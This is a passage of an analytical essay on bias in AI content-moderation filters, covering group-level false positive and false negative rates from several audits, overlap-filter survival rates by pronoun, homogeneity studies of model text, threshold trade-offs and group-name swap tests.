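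The categories make the finding more useful to the companies than a single toxicity score would, since a filter that flags mentions of disability as self-harm needs different training examples from one that flags mentions of Islam as hate.

The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring texts from each pool for each service. Some of the errors were absurd. Perspective gave a high score to a summary of *Peppa Pig* in which the children dress up as their parents, and Llama Guard flagged a summary of a story in which a zoologist has a nanny arrested for taking three ducklings from a park. Of the 50 stories read for Llama Guard, 34 contained no politics, religion, bias, sex, hate or violence. The other services' mistakes were easier to understand, because violence appeared in 24 to 32 of the 50 stories read for each, and politics appeared in 42 of the 50 comments that OpenAI's filter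 wrongly flagged.

### How acceptable was the acceptable text?

The audit's conclusions depend on its labels, and the age ratings are the most obvious weakness. Proebsting and colleagues counted a summary as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, or the television episode TV-14 or milder. They left out films from before 1985 and shows from before 1997, when the ratings were different or didn't exist. They also point out that AI companies require users to be at least 13.

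But a rating board and a moderation service apply different standards. OpenAI currently defines violent content as text that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", which covers the plot of almost any detective series. One summary that OpenAI's filter "wrongly" flagged concerns a killer who liquefies people's brains. The filter arguably applied the company's policy correctly, and the policy is stricter than the standards of American television. The researchers reply that they want to compare private standards with public ones, which is reasonable. Still, this comparison changes what a false positive means. If films about one group contain more murders, a filter with a strict rule on violence will remove more of their summaries even if it does not react to the mention of the group.

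The human labels on these comments were lenient. When the researchers read the 50 comments labelled acceptable that OpenAI's filter had flagged, they judged that 23 expressed bias against a named group. The figure was 18 for Llama Guard and 9 for Claude. One comment that Llama Guard supposedly flagged in error describes immigration as a plot to eliminate European people and complains that the newcomers will insist on Islam, so the filter was reacting to more than the mention of Muslims. The samples weren't broken down by group, so it is unclear how far the 51% for non-Christian comments would fall if stricter readers relabelled them.

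The Claude-based filter was at a further disadvantage because it was instructed to block conspiracy theories, while the people who labelled the comments were looking for toxicity. Blocking a polite comment about a conspiracy would therefore count as an error even though Claude had followed its instructions. Thirty-five of its 50 sampled errors on comments were political, so this mismatch may account for some of its high error rate.

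### Identifying the groups

When a dataset did not label the groups its texts mentioned, the researchers searched for words from lists of slurs, slang and neutral terms. They removed some words with common everyday meanings, such as "black", but kept "coconut" and "pancake" on the list of slurs for Asian people, so a tweet that used either word for food would count as a text about non-white people.

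Proebsting and colleagues tested the word lists on comments that people had tagged by hand and report accuracies between 93% and 99.8%. These numbers are less impressive than they seem, because most comments don't mention any particular group. Only 1.2% of the hand-tagged comments concern disability, so a program that never used that tag would be right 98.8% of the time, compared with 98% for the word lists.

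Little depends on the lists, which the researchers used only for the tweets, the forum posts and OpenAI's test set, about 7% of all the texts. The main results for comments come from hand-tagged data. The most striking result was the ratio of OpenAI's filter for men in the stories. It was 6.44 in the preprint by Anigboro and colleagues, where the lists identified text about men with only 77% accuracy. It fell to 5.05 after the researchers improved the accuracy to 93% and dropped the older films and shows.

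The result for men has two other problems. The first is how the researchers chose the films. Their films about men came largely from a list on a Reddit forum and Wikipedia's categories for films about kings, princes, brothers, and fathers and their children. Their films about women were those that pass the Bechdel test, which requires two named women to talk to each other about something other than a man. Films about kings probably contain more battles than films in which two women talk, so the difference between men and women in the stories may have little to do with gender.

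The second problem comes from combining the datasets. Of the 784 story texts about men, 384 come from OpenAI's test set, although that set makes up only about 7% of the pool. The published counts imply that the Claude-based filter wrongly flagged about 31% of the acceptable texts in OpenAI's set and about 7% of the film summaries. Texts about men would therefore have an above-average error rate even if the filter ignored gender. Within the separate datasets, no group's ratio for this filter exceeds 2.57, so combining them must have raised the ratio for men, which is 2.96 in the pool. The filter did flag a quarter of the acceptable texts about men, but this is partly because of where those texts came from. The comments are less affected, since the ratios in the hand-tagged dataset are almost the same as in the whole pool.

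The researchers acknowledge that the summaries differ in ways they could not account for, and that mentioning a group can't be the only cause of the over-flagging. They argue that it must be one cause, because some over-flagging remained in the template phrases, which differ only in the group named.

### Most of the audited versions have gone

Proebsting and colleagues published the audit in conference proceedings on November 4, 2025. Eight days earlier, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company had shut down text-moderation-007, the model they tested. The replacement, omni-moderation, had been available since September 2024 and is based on GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes omni-moderation as more accurate, especially in languages other than English. The company's 2026 guide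 lists the new model's accuracy for 13 categories of harm but gives no error rates by group, so it doesn't show whether the model still over-flags text about non-Christian religions.

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on April 20, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. Developers can give the same prompt to a newer Claude model, but the audit's error rates wouldn't necessarily apply to it. The researchers had used Llama Guard 2 through OctoAI, a model-hosting company that wound down its services at the end of October 2024 after Nvidia bought it, according to GeekWire's *Chip giant Nvidia acquires OctoAI, a Seattle startup*. Meta had released the model for download, so the closure ended only one way of using it. Stranisci and colleagues have since tested a successor, Llama Guard 3, on different sentences.

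Perspective will keep running only until the end of December 2026. The researchers could identify Google's version only by the month they used it, July 2024, so it is hard to tell whether a later test uses the same model.

Other audits don't fill the gap. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) reports fairness problems in the OpenAI, Perspective, Google and Clarifai services, but it tested the same retired OpenAI model. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems, including one from Mistral that Proebsting and colleagues had not covered. They built their test sentences by attaching hateful phrases to the names of groups, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. The systems disagreed widely about statements on Christians and agreed more often about race, gender and sexual orientation. These sentences can show how differently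 the systems treat hate against each group, but measuring a false positive rate requires acceptable sentences.

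## The case that the sentences differ and the filter does not

The filter behind the published survival rates follows fixed rules, so we can work out exactly how it treats each pronoun. If it treats them alike, any gap in those rates must come from the sentences.

### An overlap filter at work

The filter lists every run of five consecutive words in each sentence. A nine-word sentence has five such runs and a five-word sentence has one. It then looks for runs that occur in more than one sentence. These six invented sentences all pass the length test:

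1. They are nurses who work at the local hospital.
2. They are volunteers who work at the local school.
3. They are volunteers who work at weekends.
4. They are tired of waiting for the bus.
5. They are tired of waiting in line.
6. They are often late for dinner.

Sentences 1 and 2 share "who work at the local", 2 and 3 share "They are volunteers who work", and 4 and 5 share "They are tired of waiting". No other pair shares five words in a row. The survival rate still depends on how the programmer wrote the filter:

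| How the filter runs | Sentences kept | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goes from 1 to 6 and drops any sentence that overlaps with one already kept | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 67% |
| Does the same but starts with sentence 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 50% |
| Deletes every sentence that overlaps with any other | 6 | 17% |
| Goes in order, but in two batches (1, 3, 5 and 2, 4, 6) | All six | 100% |
| Goes in order but ignores the words "They are" | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 83% |

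Order matters because sentence 2 overlaps with both sentences 1 and 3, which don't overlap with each other. If the filter keeps sentence 2, it has to drop the other two.

The batches show the effect of pool size. Three sentences form three pairs, six form 15, and 2,000 form almost two million. Suppose that any two sentences overlap with probability *q*, independently of the rest. In a pool of *n* sentences, a filter that deletes every overlapping sentence keeps a share of about

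(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1),

and a filter that keeps the first of each match keeps about

ln(1 + *nq*) / (*nq*).

If *q* is one in 1,000, doubling the pool from 1,000 to 2,000 sentences cuts survival from 37% to 14% under the stricter rule and from 69% to 55% under the milder one, even though the model's writing is equally varied in both cases.

The opening words matter because every sentence has them. Two sentences that begin "They are" share two words, so they need only three more in common to overlap. Some Mandarin openings are longer. The program that splits the Chinese text into words would normally divide "Their way is" (他们的方式是) into four, so two sentences with this opening overlap as soon as their next word is the same. Openings like this lower the survival rate for all three pronouns, because each opening has the same number of words in every version.

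### Did each pronoun have its own pool?

The English and Mandarin papers don't state whether the researchers filtered each pronoun's sentences separately or all of them together. Liu and colleagues describe their overlap rule in half a sentence. Hu and colleagues set a minimum of 1,000 usable sentences "per model per sentence group", which suggests they filtered each group separately. Their code is public on the Open Science Framework, so anyone can check.

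The difference matters because sentences with different pronouns can overlap. "We are tired of waiting for news" and sentence 4 share "are tired of waiting for". In a combined pool, a filter that keeps the first sentence in each match would keep more sentences with whichever pronoun it processed first. If Liu and colleagues had combined their pools and processed them in the order they list their openings (We, default They, feminine They), the feminine sentences would have come last and had the most earlier sentences to match. They would have survived less often than the default ones even if the model had written the same things about both.

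This probably isn't the main cause of the gaps. "We" would have had an advantage in that order, yet it has the lowest survival rate in six of the ten models. Sentences with different pronouns should also overlap less often, since they need four matching words after "are", while sentences with the same pronoun need only three. But a combined pool could still have widened the feminine gap, and the paper's appendix lacks the sentence that would have ruled this out.

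### What happens if the pronouns are exchanged

Suppose each pronoun had its own pool, and 他们 were replaced with 她们 in every default sentence a model wrote. The survival rate would not change, because the filter would remove exactly the same sentences. The pronouns are equally long, so every sentence would keep its length. Any two sentences that shared five words in a row would still do so, because the replacement changes both in the same way. No new matches would appear unless a sentence already contained both pronouns, and exchanging the two pronouns instead of replacing one avoids that problem.

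The filter therefore can't be reacting to the feminine pronoun. If 78.3% of DeepSeek-V3's feminine sentences survive and 84.6% of its default ones do, the model must have continued the two pronouns differently. The argument works almost as well in English, where "They" is two letters longer than "We" but the ten-character minimum hardly matters.

The argument depends on the pools being the same size. Liu and colleagues describe drawing the same number of sentences for every pronoun. Hu and colleagues' pools could differ, but GPT-4's appear to have been equal, and the rates in nine of the other comparisons suggest the same because they are exact fractions of 3,000 or 5,000. "We" survives less often in all ten, by 0.2 to 24.1 percentage points, so unequal pools can't fully explain the English gap.

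### Is survival a measure of variety?

If the gap comes from the writing, Hu and colleagues may be right to treat survival as a measure of variety, and their data support this fairly well. They added the random context sentence to make the output more varied. In the six models that answered both prompts, it raised survival of "They" sentences by 11 to 49 percentage points. Survival of "We" sentences rose by 22 to 48 points in five of those models and fell by two points in the sixth, an older OpenAI model where 58% of "We" sentences survived without the added context. Smaller pools may explain some of the increase, but the filter was the same, so most of it presumably came from the writing.

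Hu and colleagues also used a statistical topic model to sort the sentences from 51 models into 60 topics, and the topics of the "We" and "They" sentences differed significantly.

Survival is still a crude measure of variety. Sentences 1 and 2 in the invented pool describe different people in different places, but the filter treats them as a match. It would accept "They are fed up with queueing" alongside sentence 5, although the two mean the same thing. The published rates also combine removals from the overlap test and the length test. If a model tends to write four-word sentences about women and longer ones about people in general, the feminine survival rate will fall even if no two sentences are alike. This could happen in Mandarin, where the ten-character minimum removes some complete sentences. Publishing the removals for each test separately would show how much of the gap is due to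 repetition.

### Do models write more uniformly about women?

Researchers have studied the variety of text about different groups without using survival rates. Psychologists have found that people tend to see members of groups with less power or status as more alike than members of dominant groups. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested whether ChatGPT does something similar.

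The researchers asked GPT-3.5 for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women in 13 formats, such as a biography, a social media profile and a horror story. They collected 500 texts for each combination of group, gender and format, or 52,000 in all. They then used an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grammar, and calculated how similar these numbers were for every pair of texts from the same prompt.

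Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the similarity scores vary). The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by 0.037, about a ninth of the gap for African Americans.

Even that small figure came almost entirely from texts about Hispanic Americans, which were more alike for women than for men by 0.13. The difference was about 0.01 among African and Asian Americans and zero among White Americans. All these differences but the last are statistically significant, but significance means little here, because the analysis covers 13 million pairs and each text appears in 499 of them.

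The two most similar texts about African American men both begin "In a world divided by prejudice, he" and describe a man overcoming stereotypes, so an overlap filter would have removed at least one of them. Lee and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the subject belonged to a racial minority. This explained only part of the similarity, because even among texts unrelated to hardship, those about minorities were more alike.

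They suggest two possible causes, both in the training data. The data may contain fewer texts about some groups, which gives a model fewer examples to draw on, or the texts may repeat the same stereotypes. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) adds a cause in the model itself, "mode collapse", in which a model concentrates on the most typical patterns in its training data and weakens or drops the rest. This could turn a modest imbalance in the training data into a larger one in the output. The paper also reports gender bias in stories by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

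### The follow-up studies disagree

A later experiment found a much larger gender gap. Lee (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, showed 60 computer-generated faces of Black and White men and women to GPT-4o mini and asked for 50 stories about each. Lee repeated this at five settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and five of top-p, which controls how many unlikely words it may choose from.

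Stories about women were more alike than stories about men at every temperature setting, by at least 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that making the output more random would not remove a gender gap. Stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people at every setting except the highest, where the difference reversed.

The size of the gender gap is less convincing. The Black and White faces came in matched sets with the same features and expression, but the men's and women's faces had to come from different sets, 15 for each gender. If the women's faces happened to look more alike, the stories about them would too. Lee also used a single encoder. The 2024 study had used three from the same family, and the gender difference among White and Asian Americans reversed with the two that Lee did not use.

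*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) studied a different task, in which models describe themselves while playing a person from a given group. Across five models, it found flatter portrayals of marginalised gender and racial groups, and less varied descriptions for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas than for others. The models also answered in a language other than English for up to 10.5% of Hispanic personas, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group. A Spanish sentence will rarely share five consecutive words with an English one, so an overlap filter could rate the Hispanic texts as more varied than they are.

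The main challenge to this argument is *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), which Lee submitted a month after the original paper appeared. The study used no encoders. It had GPT-4 complete prompts about 18 features of everyday situations with a single word or expression, then measured variety as the probability that two randomly chosen answers would differ. Across five experiments, the differences between groups changed greatly with the situation and the wording of the prompt. The paper concludes that the earlier results may reflect biases in the encoders rather than in the language models.

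Single words are a poor guide to whole sentences, so this doesn't refute the original finding. But it makes the Mandarin survival rates more interesting. The feminine They has the lower rate in all ten models, and encoder bias can't be the reason, because an overlap filter compares words directly, without an encoder.

But the Mandarin study reports no rate for men, and the default 他们 can refer to an army, a football team, a married couple or a company's staff. A model has more to write about when the pronoun covers more kinds of people, so the feminine sentences could be more repetitive even if the model had no stereotypes about women. A pronoun used only for men might also lead to more repetitive sentences. Lee and colleagues avoided most of this problem by naming the gender in every prompt, and they found hardly any difference between women and men.

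Liu and colleagues could investigate this further with the text they already have. Their models also wrote about 240 named groups, including "males" and "females", but the paper gives survival rates only by pronoun. If "females" survived less often than "males", the breadth of the default pronoun would be a much less plausible explanation.

### "We" is not a subordinate group

"We" survives less often than the default "They" in every model in both studies, whereas it should do well if low survival reflected low social status. Models also produce more uniform text about "us", which is the opposite of the usual finding that people tend to see their own group as varied and other groups as all alike. Some psychologists have found that members of minorities see their own group as the more uniform one, but as Lee points out, the idea of an ingroup doesn't apply very well to a language model.

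The sentences suggest a more ordinary explanation. Companies, institutions and officials write a great deal of the text in which "we" appears, and they reuse the same phrases. When Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to complete "We are" without context, it produced customer-service language such as "We are always ready to assist you" and "We are a team committed to achieving our goals". A smaller model produced an apology for the inconvenience. In Mandarin, one base model produced a patriotic speech beginning "We are the new youth of the Chinese nation". "They" can refer to almost anyone and, in English, almost anything, including shoes and planets.

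The breadth of the pronoun could therefore explain both gaps, since "They" covers more than "We" and the default 他们 covers more than 她们. This is a guess from a handful of examples, and it doesn't explain everything, such as why the feminine They falls below "We" in four models. But it fits the overall pattern better than social status does, because status doesn't explain why "We" would be repetitive. Stereotypes about women may still contribute to the feminine gap, but the survival rates can't show how much, and the results of direct studies of men and women range from almost no difference to a fairly large one.

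### Moderation filters read the pronoun too

Swapping the pronouns proves something only because an overlap filter ignores what words mean. A toxicity classifier or guardrail model takes the pronoun as part of its input, so changing 他们 to 她们 may change its score. Experiments are needed to show whether it does.

In the Mandarin study, Liu and colleagues found that Perspective API gave higher toxicity scores to several models' sentences about the feminine They (她们) than to their sentences about the default They, especially for base models. Perhaps the models wrote nastier things about women. One of the published examples says that "they" are often labelled "bad women", and a fair classifier might well give that a high score. Or perhaps Perspective gives a higher score to any sentence containing 她们. The scores fit both explanations, because the pronoun and the rest of the sentence changed together.

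A moderation gap can also come from the writing alone. ChatGPT wrote more about hardship and adversity in its texts about racial minorities, and a filter sensitive to those subjects would flag more of these texts regardless of which group they described.

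## The case that hateful sentences about some groups are removed too rarely

A filter can also harm a group by keeping sentences that abuse it, so a high survival rate can be bad for the group. David Hartmann, a Berlin researcher who audits moderation software, argues in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025) that hate left online makes people feel less safe, discourages the targeted groups from taking part and can eventually lead to violence.

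Most hateful posts stay online, at least on Twitter. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, although Twitter's rules prohibited them. Hateful tweets disappeared at most 2.8 percentage points more often than neutral ones, while scams disappeared 29 points more often.

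These figures describe the whole platform, including its human moderators and probably some users who deleted their own tweets. They also don't compare groups, because that requires a false negative rate for each group, which Proebsting and colleagues did not measure.

### Both kinds of error in five services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Perspective API and services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft flagged harmless text and how often they missed hateful text. The researchers sent about five million queries between March and August 2024, using four datasets in which about half the texts were hateful. The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit, while SBIC and ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, profanity or open threats. A language model wrote the ToxiGen texts.

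In each cell, the first number is the share of hateful texts that the service missed and the second is the share of acceptable texts that it flagged:

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% / 7% | 25% / 13% | 8% / 8% | 20% / 44% |
| Google | 36% / 39% | 22% / 50% | 2% / 58% | 4% / 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% / 16% | 42% / 32% | 28% / 20% | 10% / 61% |
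| OpenAI | 33% / 6% | 53% / 9% | 26% / 17% | 9% / 41% |
| Perspective | 75% / 1% | 55% / 22% | 21% / 3% | 21% / 42% |

Every service missed at least a third of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. They missed much less in HateXplain, but they also flagged between 41% and 77% of its acceptable posts.

To find out why, two of the researchers read 928 wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 missed ones from ToxiGen and HateXplain. They also masked words in each text and recorded how the score changed. Words such as "gay" and "jews" raised scores. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 6% of Perspective's wrongful flags and 27% of Microsoft's. Counter-speech, which quotes or refers to hate to condemn it, made up 6% to 9% of each service's wrongful flags. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, made up 10% of OpenAI's and none of Google's or Perspective's.

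Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the missed texts, and hateful claims worded like neutral descriptions made up another 15% to 22%. But the researchers judged that 7% to 12% of the missed texts weren't hateful, and they were unsure about another 12% to 18%. The services' real false negative rates on these two datasets are therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

### Which groups get the least protection?

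The audit is less clear about groups than about services, because it reports group error rates mostly in words. According to its results section, the services most often missed abuse of disabled people, followed by abuse of Asian and Latino people, especially with Microsoft's service. The abstract instead singles out LGBTQIA+ people.

The published ranking scores, called AUC, give the abstract some support. They estimate how often a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random acceptable one, so 50% is no better than chance. On ToxiGen, four of the five services had AUCs 17 to 22 points lower for texts about LGBTQIA+ people than for texts about women, while OpenAI's was four points higher. But a low AUC can come from missed hate, wrongful flags or both.

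Hartmann and colleagues suggest that hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people is scarce in the training data, so the classifiers haven't learned to recognise it. This is plausible, but the companies disclose too little about their data for outsiders to check.

*Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) found that language models prompted to detect implicit hate caught only 42% to 59% of it and did particularly badly on texts about LGBTQ people and women. In the five-service audit, by contrast, the services classified texts about women most accurately. The studies may disagree because they used different texts, though *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that hate against some groups is still missed more often when only the group's name changes.

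### Twitch's AutoMod

Broadcasters on the streaming site Twitch use AutoMod to filter their live chat. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent AutoMod more than 107,000 comments through private test channels, with all four of its discrimination filters at the strictest setting.

| Dataset | Hateful messages missed | Acceptable messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
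| SBIC | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged 41% of the hateful messages and 41% of the acceptable ones, so a flagged message was no more likely to be hateful than an unflagged one. DynaHate's annotators wrote its messages to fool classifiers, so ordinary chat should be easier to classify.

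A filter can catch far more hate than AutoMod without wrongly flagging many more acceptable messages. The researchers gave Twitch's guidelines to seven openly available language models, which caught 72% to 86% of the hateful messages in a balanced sample, while AutoMod caught 24%. The published scores imply that the models wrongly flagged roughly 19% to 37% of acceptable messages and AutoMod 17%. The two models with the fewest wrongful flags caught about three times as much hate as AutoMod, with only slightly more wrongful flags.

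The audit also tested each discrimination filter on the kind of hate it should catch. The disability filter caught 10.6%, the race, ethnicity and religion filter 12.3%, the sexuality and gender filter 17.5% and the misogyny filter 19.0%. The disability filter's low rate doesn't show that disabled people get the least protection, because about 78% of the texts about disability came from ToxiGen, where every filter did badly, compared with 29% of the misogynistic texts. On the other two datasets in this test, the disability filter caught about 38%, more than any of the others.

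With all four filters on, AutoMod was better at blocking hate against men, Black people and people with mental disabilities than hate against the other groups tested. But the texts labelled "men" are DynaHate messages about gay, Asian and Black men, so they don't show how well AutoMod blocks hate against men in general.

### One threshold for two groups

An operator who wants to catch more hate can lower the filter's threshold. The false negative rate will then fall or stay the same, and the false positive rate will rise or stay the same. The size of each change depends on the scores the filter gives the group's sentences.

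Suppose there are 100 hateful and 100 acceptable sentences about each of two invented groups, D and E. Hate against D is mostly implicit, so it gets low scores. Members of E often use a reclaimed slur, so even acceptable sentences about them score fairly high.

| Score | D: hateful | D: acceptable | E: hateful | E: acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 10 | 0 | 60 | 5 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 1 | 25 | 15 |
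| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Below 0.4 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 50 |

Adding up the rows gives the errors at each threshold:

| Threshold | D: hate missed | D: acceptable removed | E: hate missed | E: acceptable removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 0% | 40% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 1% | 15% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

At a threshold of 0.6, the filter misses 70% of the hateful sentences about D, so D's members could reasonably ask for a lower one. Lowering it to 0.4 removes another 30 hateful sentences about D and only four more acceptable ones. But it also removes another 30 acceptable sentences about E, along with ten more hateful ones.

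When hate is rare, the lower threshold removes more acceptable sentences for each additional hateful one. If one sentence in 100 is hateful, then for every 10,000 sentences about E, the lower threshold removes 10 more hateful sentences and 2,970 more acceptable ones. For every 10,000 sentences about D, it removes 30 more hateful sentences and 396 more acceptable ones.

The operator could set a separate threshold for each group. With 0.4 for D and 0.8 for E, the filter would miss 40% of the hateful sentences and remove 5% of the acceptable ones for each group. That would be even-handed, but the filter would have to identify which group each sentence is about, and the operator would need a rule for sentences about both. Reducing both errors at once would require a classifier that better separates hateful from acceptable sentences.

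Real classifiers seem to need different thresholds for different text. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75% of the hate and wrongly flagged 1% of the acceptable texts, but its AUC was 83%, so a lower threshold would have caught much more. On HateXplain, however, it already flagged 42% of the acceptable posts. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that language models used to rate comments apply a higher or lower threshold for hatefulness depending on whom the comment targets. Hartmann and colleagues audited services from five companies, and only Perspective came with practical advice on choosing a threshold.

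### Stricter filtering may not protect anyone

People who worry about over-removal reply that the same filter can remove harmless messages and miss abusive ones involving the same group. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, trace both errors to filters classifying messages by their vocabulary instead of by what the messages do. Such a filter removes a reclaimed slur but keeps a politely worded insult. Making it stricter may remove more of the targeted group's own speech without catching much more of the abuse.

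Moving the filters in Twitch's AutoMod from "Some" to "Maximum" raised the share of hate caught in the Implicit Hate Corpus from 6.31% to 6.42%, or about seven more messages out of roughly 6,000. Shukla and colleagues also had GPT-4o write educational or encouraging sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at "Some" and 98.5% at "Maximum", although Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering context. The researchers chose phrases that were likely to cause trouble, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary chat. In these tests, though, the stricter setting blocked more educational and encouraging sentences while catching almost no more hate.

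Google's service was strict with texts about Jewish people but distinguished poorly between hateful and acceptable ones. ToxiGen has 200 of each, and the service flagged 385 of the 400. It therefore missed at most 15 hateful texts, but it also flagged at least 185 acceptable ones.

Detectors make similar mistakes on text written by language models. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Perspective flagged 595 samples about gay people as hate speech, and 508 of them were harmless. One harmless sample that detectors flagged included the words "I'm glad I'm gay".

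Still, strict filters sometimes do protect people. Sabadin and colleagues tested guardrail models on implicit hate and on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. In English, PolyGuard missed only 0.7% of the hate but flagged 60.7% of the harmless sentences. The larger of two Qwen3Guard models missed 8.6% and flagged 26.2%, so someone who cares only about missed hate would choose PolyGuard.

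The smaller Qwen3Guard missed 15.0% and flagged 41.3%. The larger one did better on both measures, which adjusting a threshold could not achieve. Developers built these models to judge requests to chatbots, so the rates may overstate their errors on that task. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds online safety systems.

The same study shows that counting only wrongful removals can be misleading. By that measure, a list of offensive words was perfectly fair to Hindi speakers, since it flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences. It also missed all of the hateful ones, because the list was in Hindi script and the test sentences were in the Latin alphabet.

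Tonneau and colleagues propose using the scores to choose which tweets people review. About half of the hateful tweets in their sample were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Only about 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so automatically deleting that 3.2% would remove roughly 21 other tweets for every hateful one. GPT-5.1 also caught most of the hateful tweets only by flagging far more that weren't hateful. Human reviewers could sort through the high-scoring tweets, but the company had too few moderators. In a simulation with the number it reported, they prevented only 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

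## Does the difference remain when only the group name changes?

When a filter wrongly flags more comments about Muslims than about Christians, the cause could be the group's name or the rest of the comment, because people write different things about the two groups. A group-name swap keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. The researcher writes a template such as "I live with two ___", fills the gap with different group names and sends every version to the filter. If the filter flags "I live with two Muslims" but passes "I live with two immigrants", the rest of the sentence can't explain the difference.

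A single odd result proves little, so researchers use hundreds of templates and compare error rates. The method also saves a lot of labelling, because researchers assume that if a sentence about Muslims is acceptable, the same sentence about another group should be too. Some of the results below cast doubt on that assumption.

### Origin of the method

Jigsaw's researchers developed the method after an early toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the training data, which consisted of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly one comment in ten was toxic, more than half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic, and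 the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

To measure the effect, they put 51 identity words into the same templates, such as "I hate all ___" and "I am a ___ person, ask me anything". This produced 77,000 phrases, half of them toxic. They then retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra passages from Wikipedia articles that used the worst-affected words harmlessly. This reduced the average gap between a word's false positive rate and the overall rate from about 15 percentage points to about 10. (These averages assume that the published totals add up all ten training runs, because the totals are too large for one model with 51 words.) Adding 4,620 random passages instead didn't help, which is good evidence that the imbalance in the training data had caused part of the bias.

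### Forty words in the same phrases

Proebsting and colleagues included these phrases in their audit of moderation services. The table shows the speech suppression ratio (1 is the service's usual rate) for the three services that return flags. The word counts follow from the published phrase counts, which are all multiples of 1,514.

| Group | Words | OpenAI | Llama Guard 2 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
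| Men | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.91 |
| Women | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.56 |
| White | 2 | 0 | 1.15 | 5.15 |
| Non-white | 13 | 0 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| Christian | 3 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Non-Christian | 5 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Straight | 2 | 1.83 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| LGBT | 10 | 3.59 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Disability | 3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.89 |

The ratio of 3.59 for LGBT words is close to the highest possible. These words make up ten of the 40, so the ratio would be 4 if they received every wrongful flag. About 90% of OpenAI's wrongful flags were for LGBT words and 9% were for the two words for straight people. The filter was evidently reacting to sexual orientation in general, but a typical LGBT word still received about twice as many wrongful flags as a typical word for straight people.

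The zeros don't show that the filter would ignore the same names in ordinary text, because OpenAI had trained it on sentences made from similar templates. That training also makes the filter's failure on LGBT words more striking.

The two words for white people account for about a quarter of the Claude-based filter's wrongful flags. One of them is presumably "white", and a single word could have produced the whole effect. The assumption that swapping the group name shouldn't change the result may also be weaker here, because praise for white people can sound like a white nationalist slogan when the same praise for another group doesn't. That might justify treating the two differently, but it wouldn't justify flagging a phrase as plain as "I am white".

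Most importantly, the templates don't reproduce the over-flagging of text about non-Christian religions that all three services showed in ordinary comments. The ratios in ordinary comments were 1.80 to 2.19, the audit's strongest evidence that filters react to a group, but in the templates they are 0.10, 0.71 and 0.85. So the names of these religions can't be enough by themselves to trigger the filters. Either other content in the comments triggered them, such as arguments about terrorism or immigration, or the filters react to a name only when it appears with such content. The templates are phrases of two or three words, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

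### A more realistic set of sentences

Some of the phrases in that test, such as "hug gay", hardly resemble anything people post. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote a more realistic set, *HateCheck*, after interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. It has 3,728 English texts, averaging about nine words. Many of the harmless ones look like hate at first glance, including "No [group] deserves to die" and sentences that quote an insult to condemn it. Five annotators checked each text, and the researchers kept only those where at least four agreed with the intended label.

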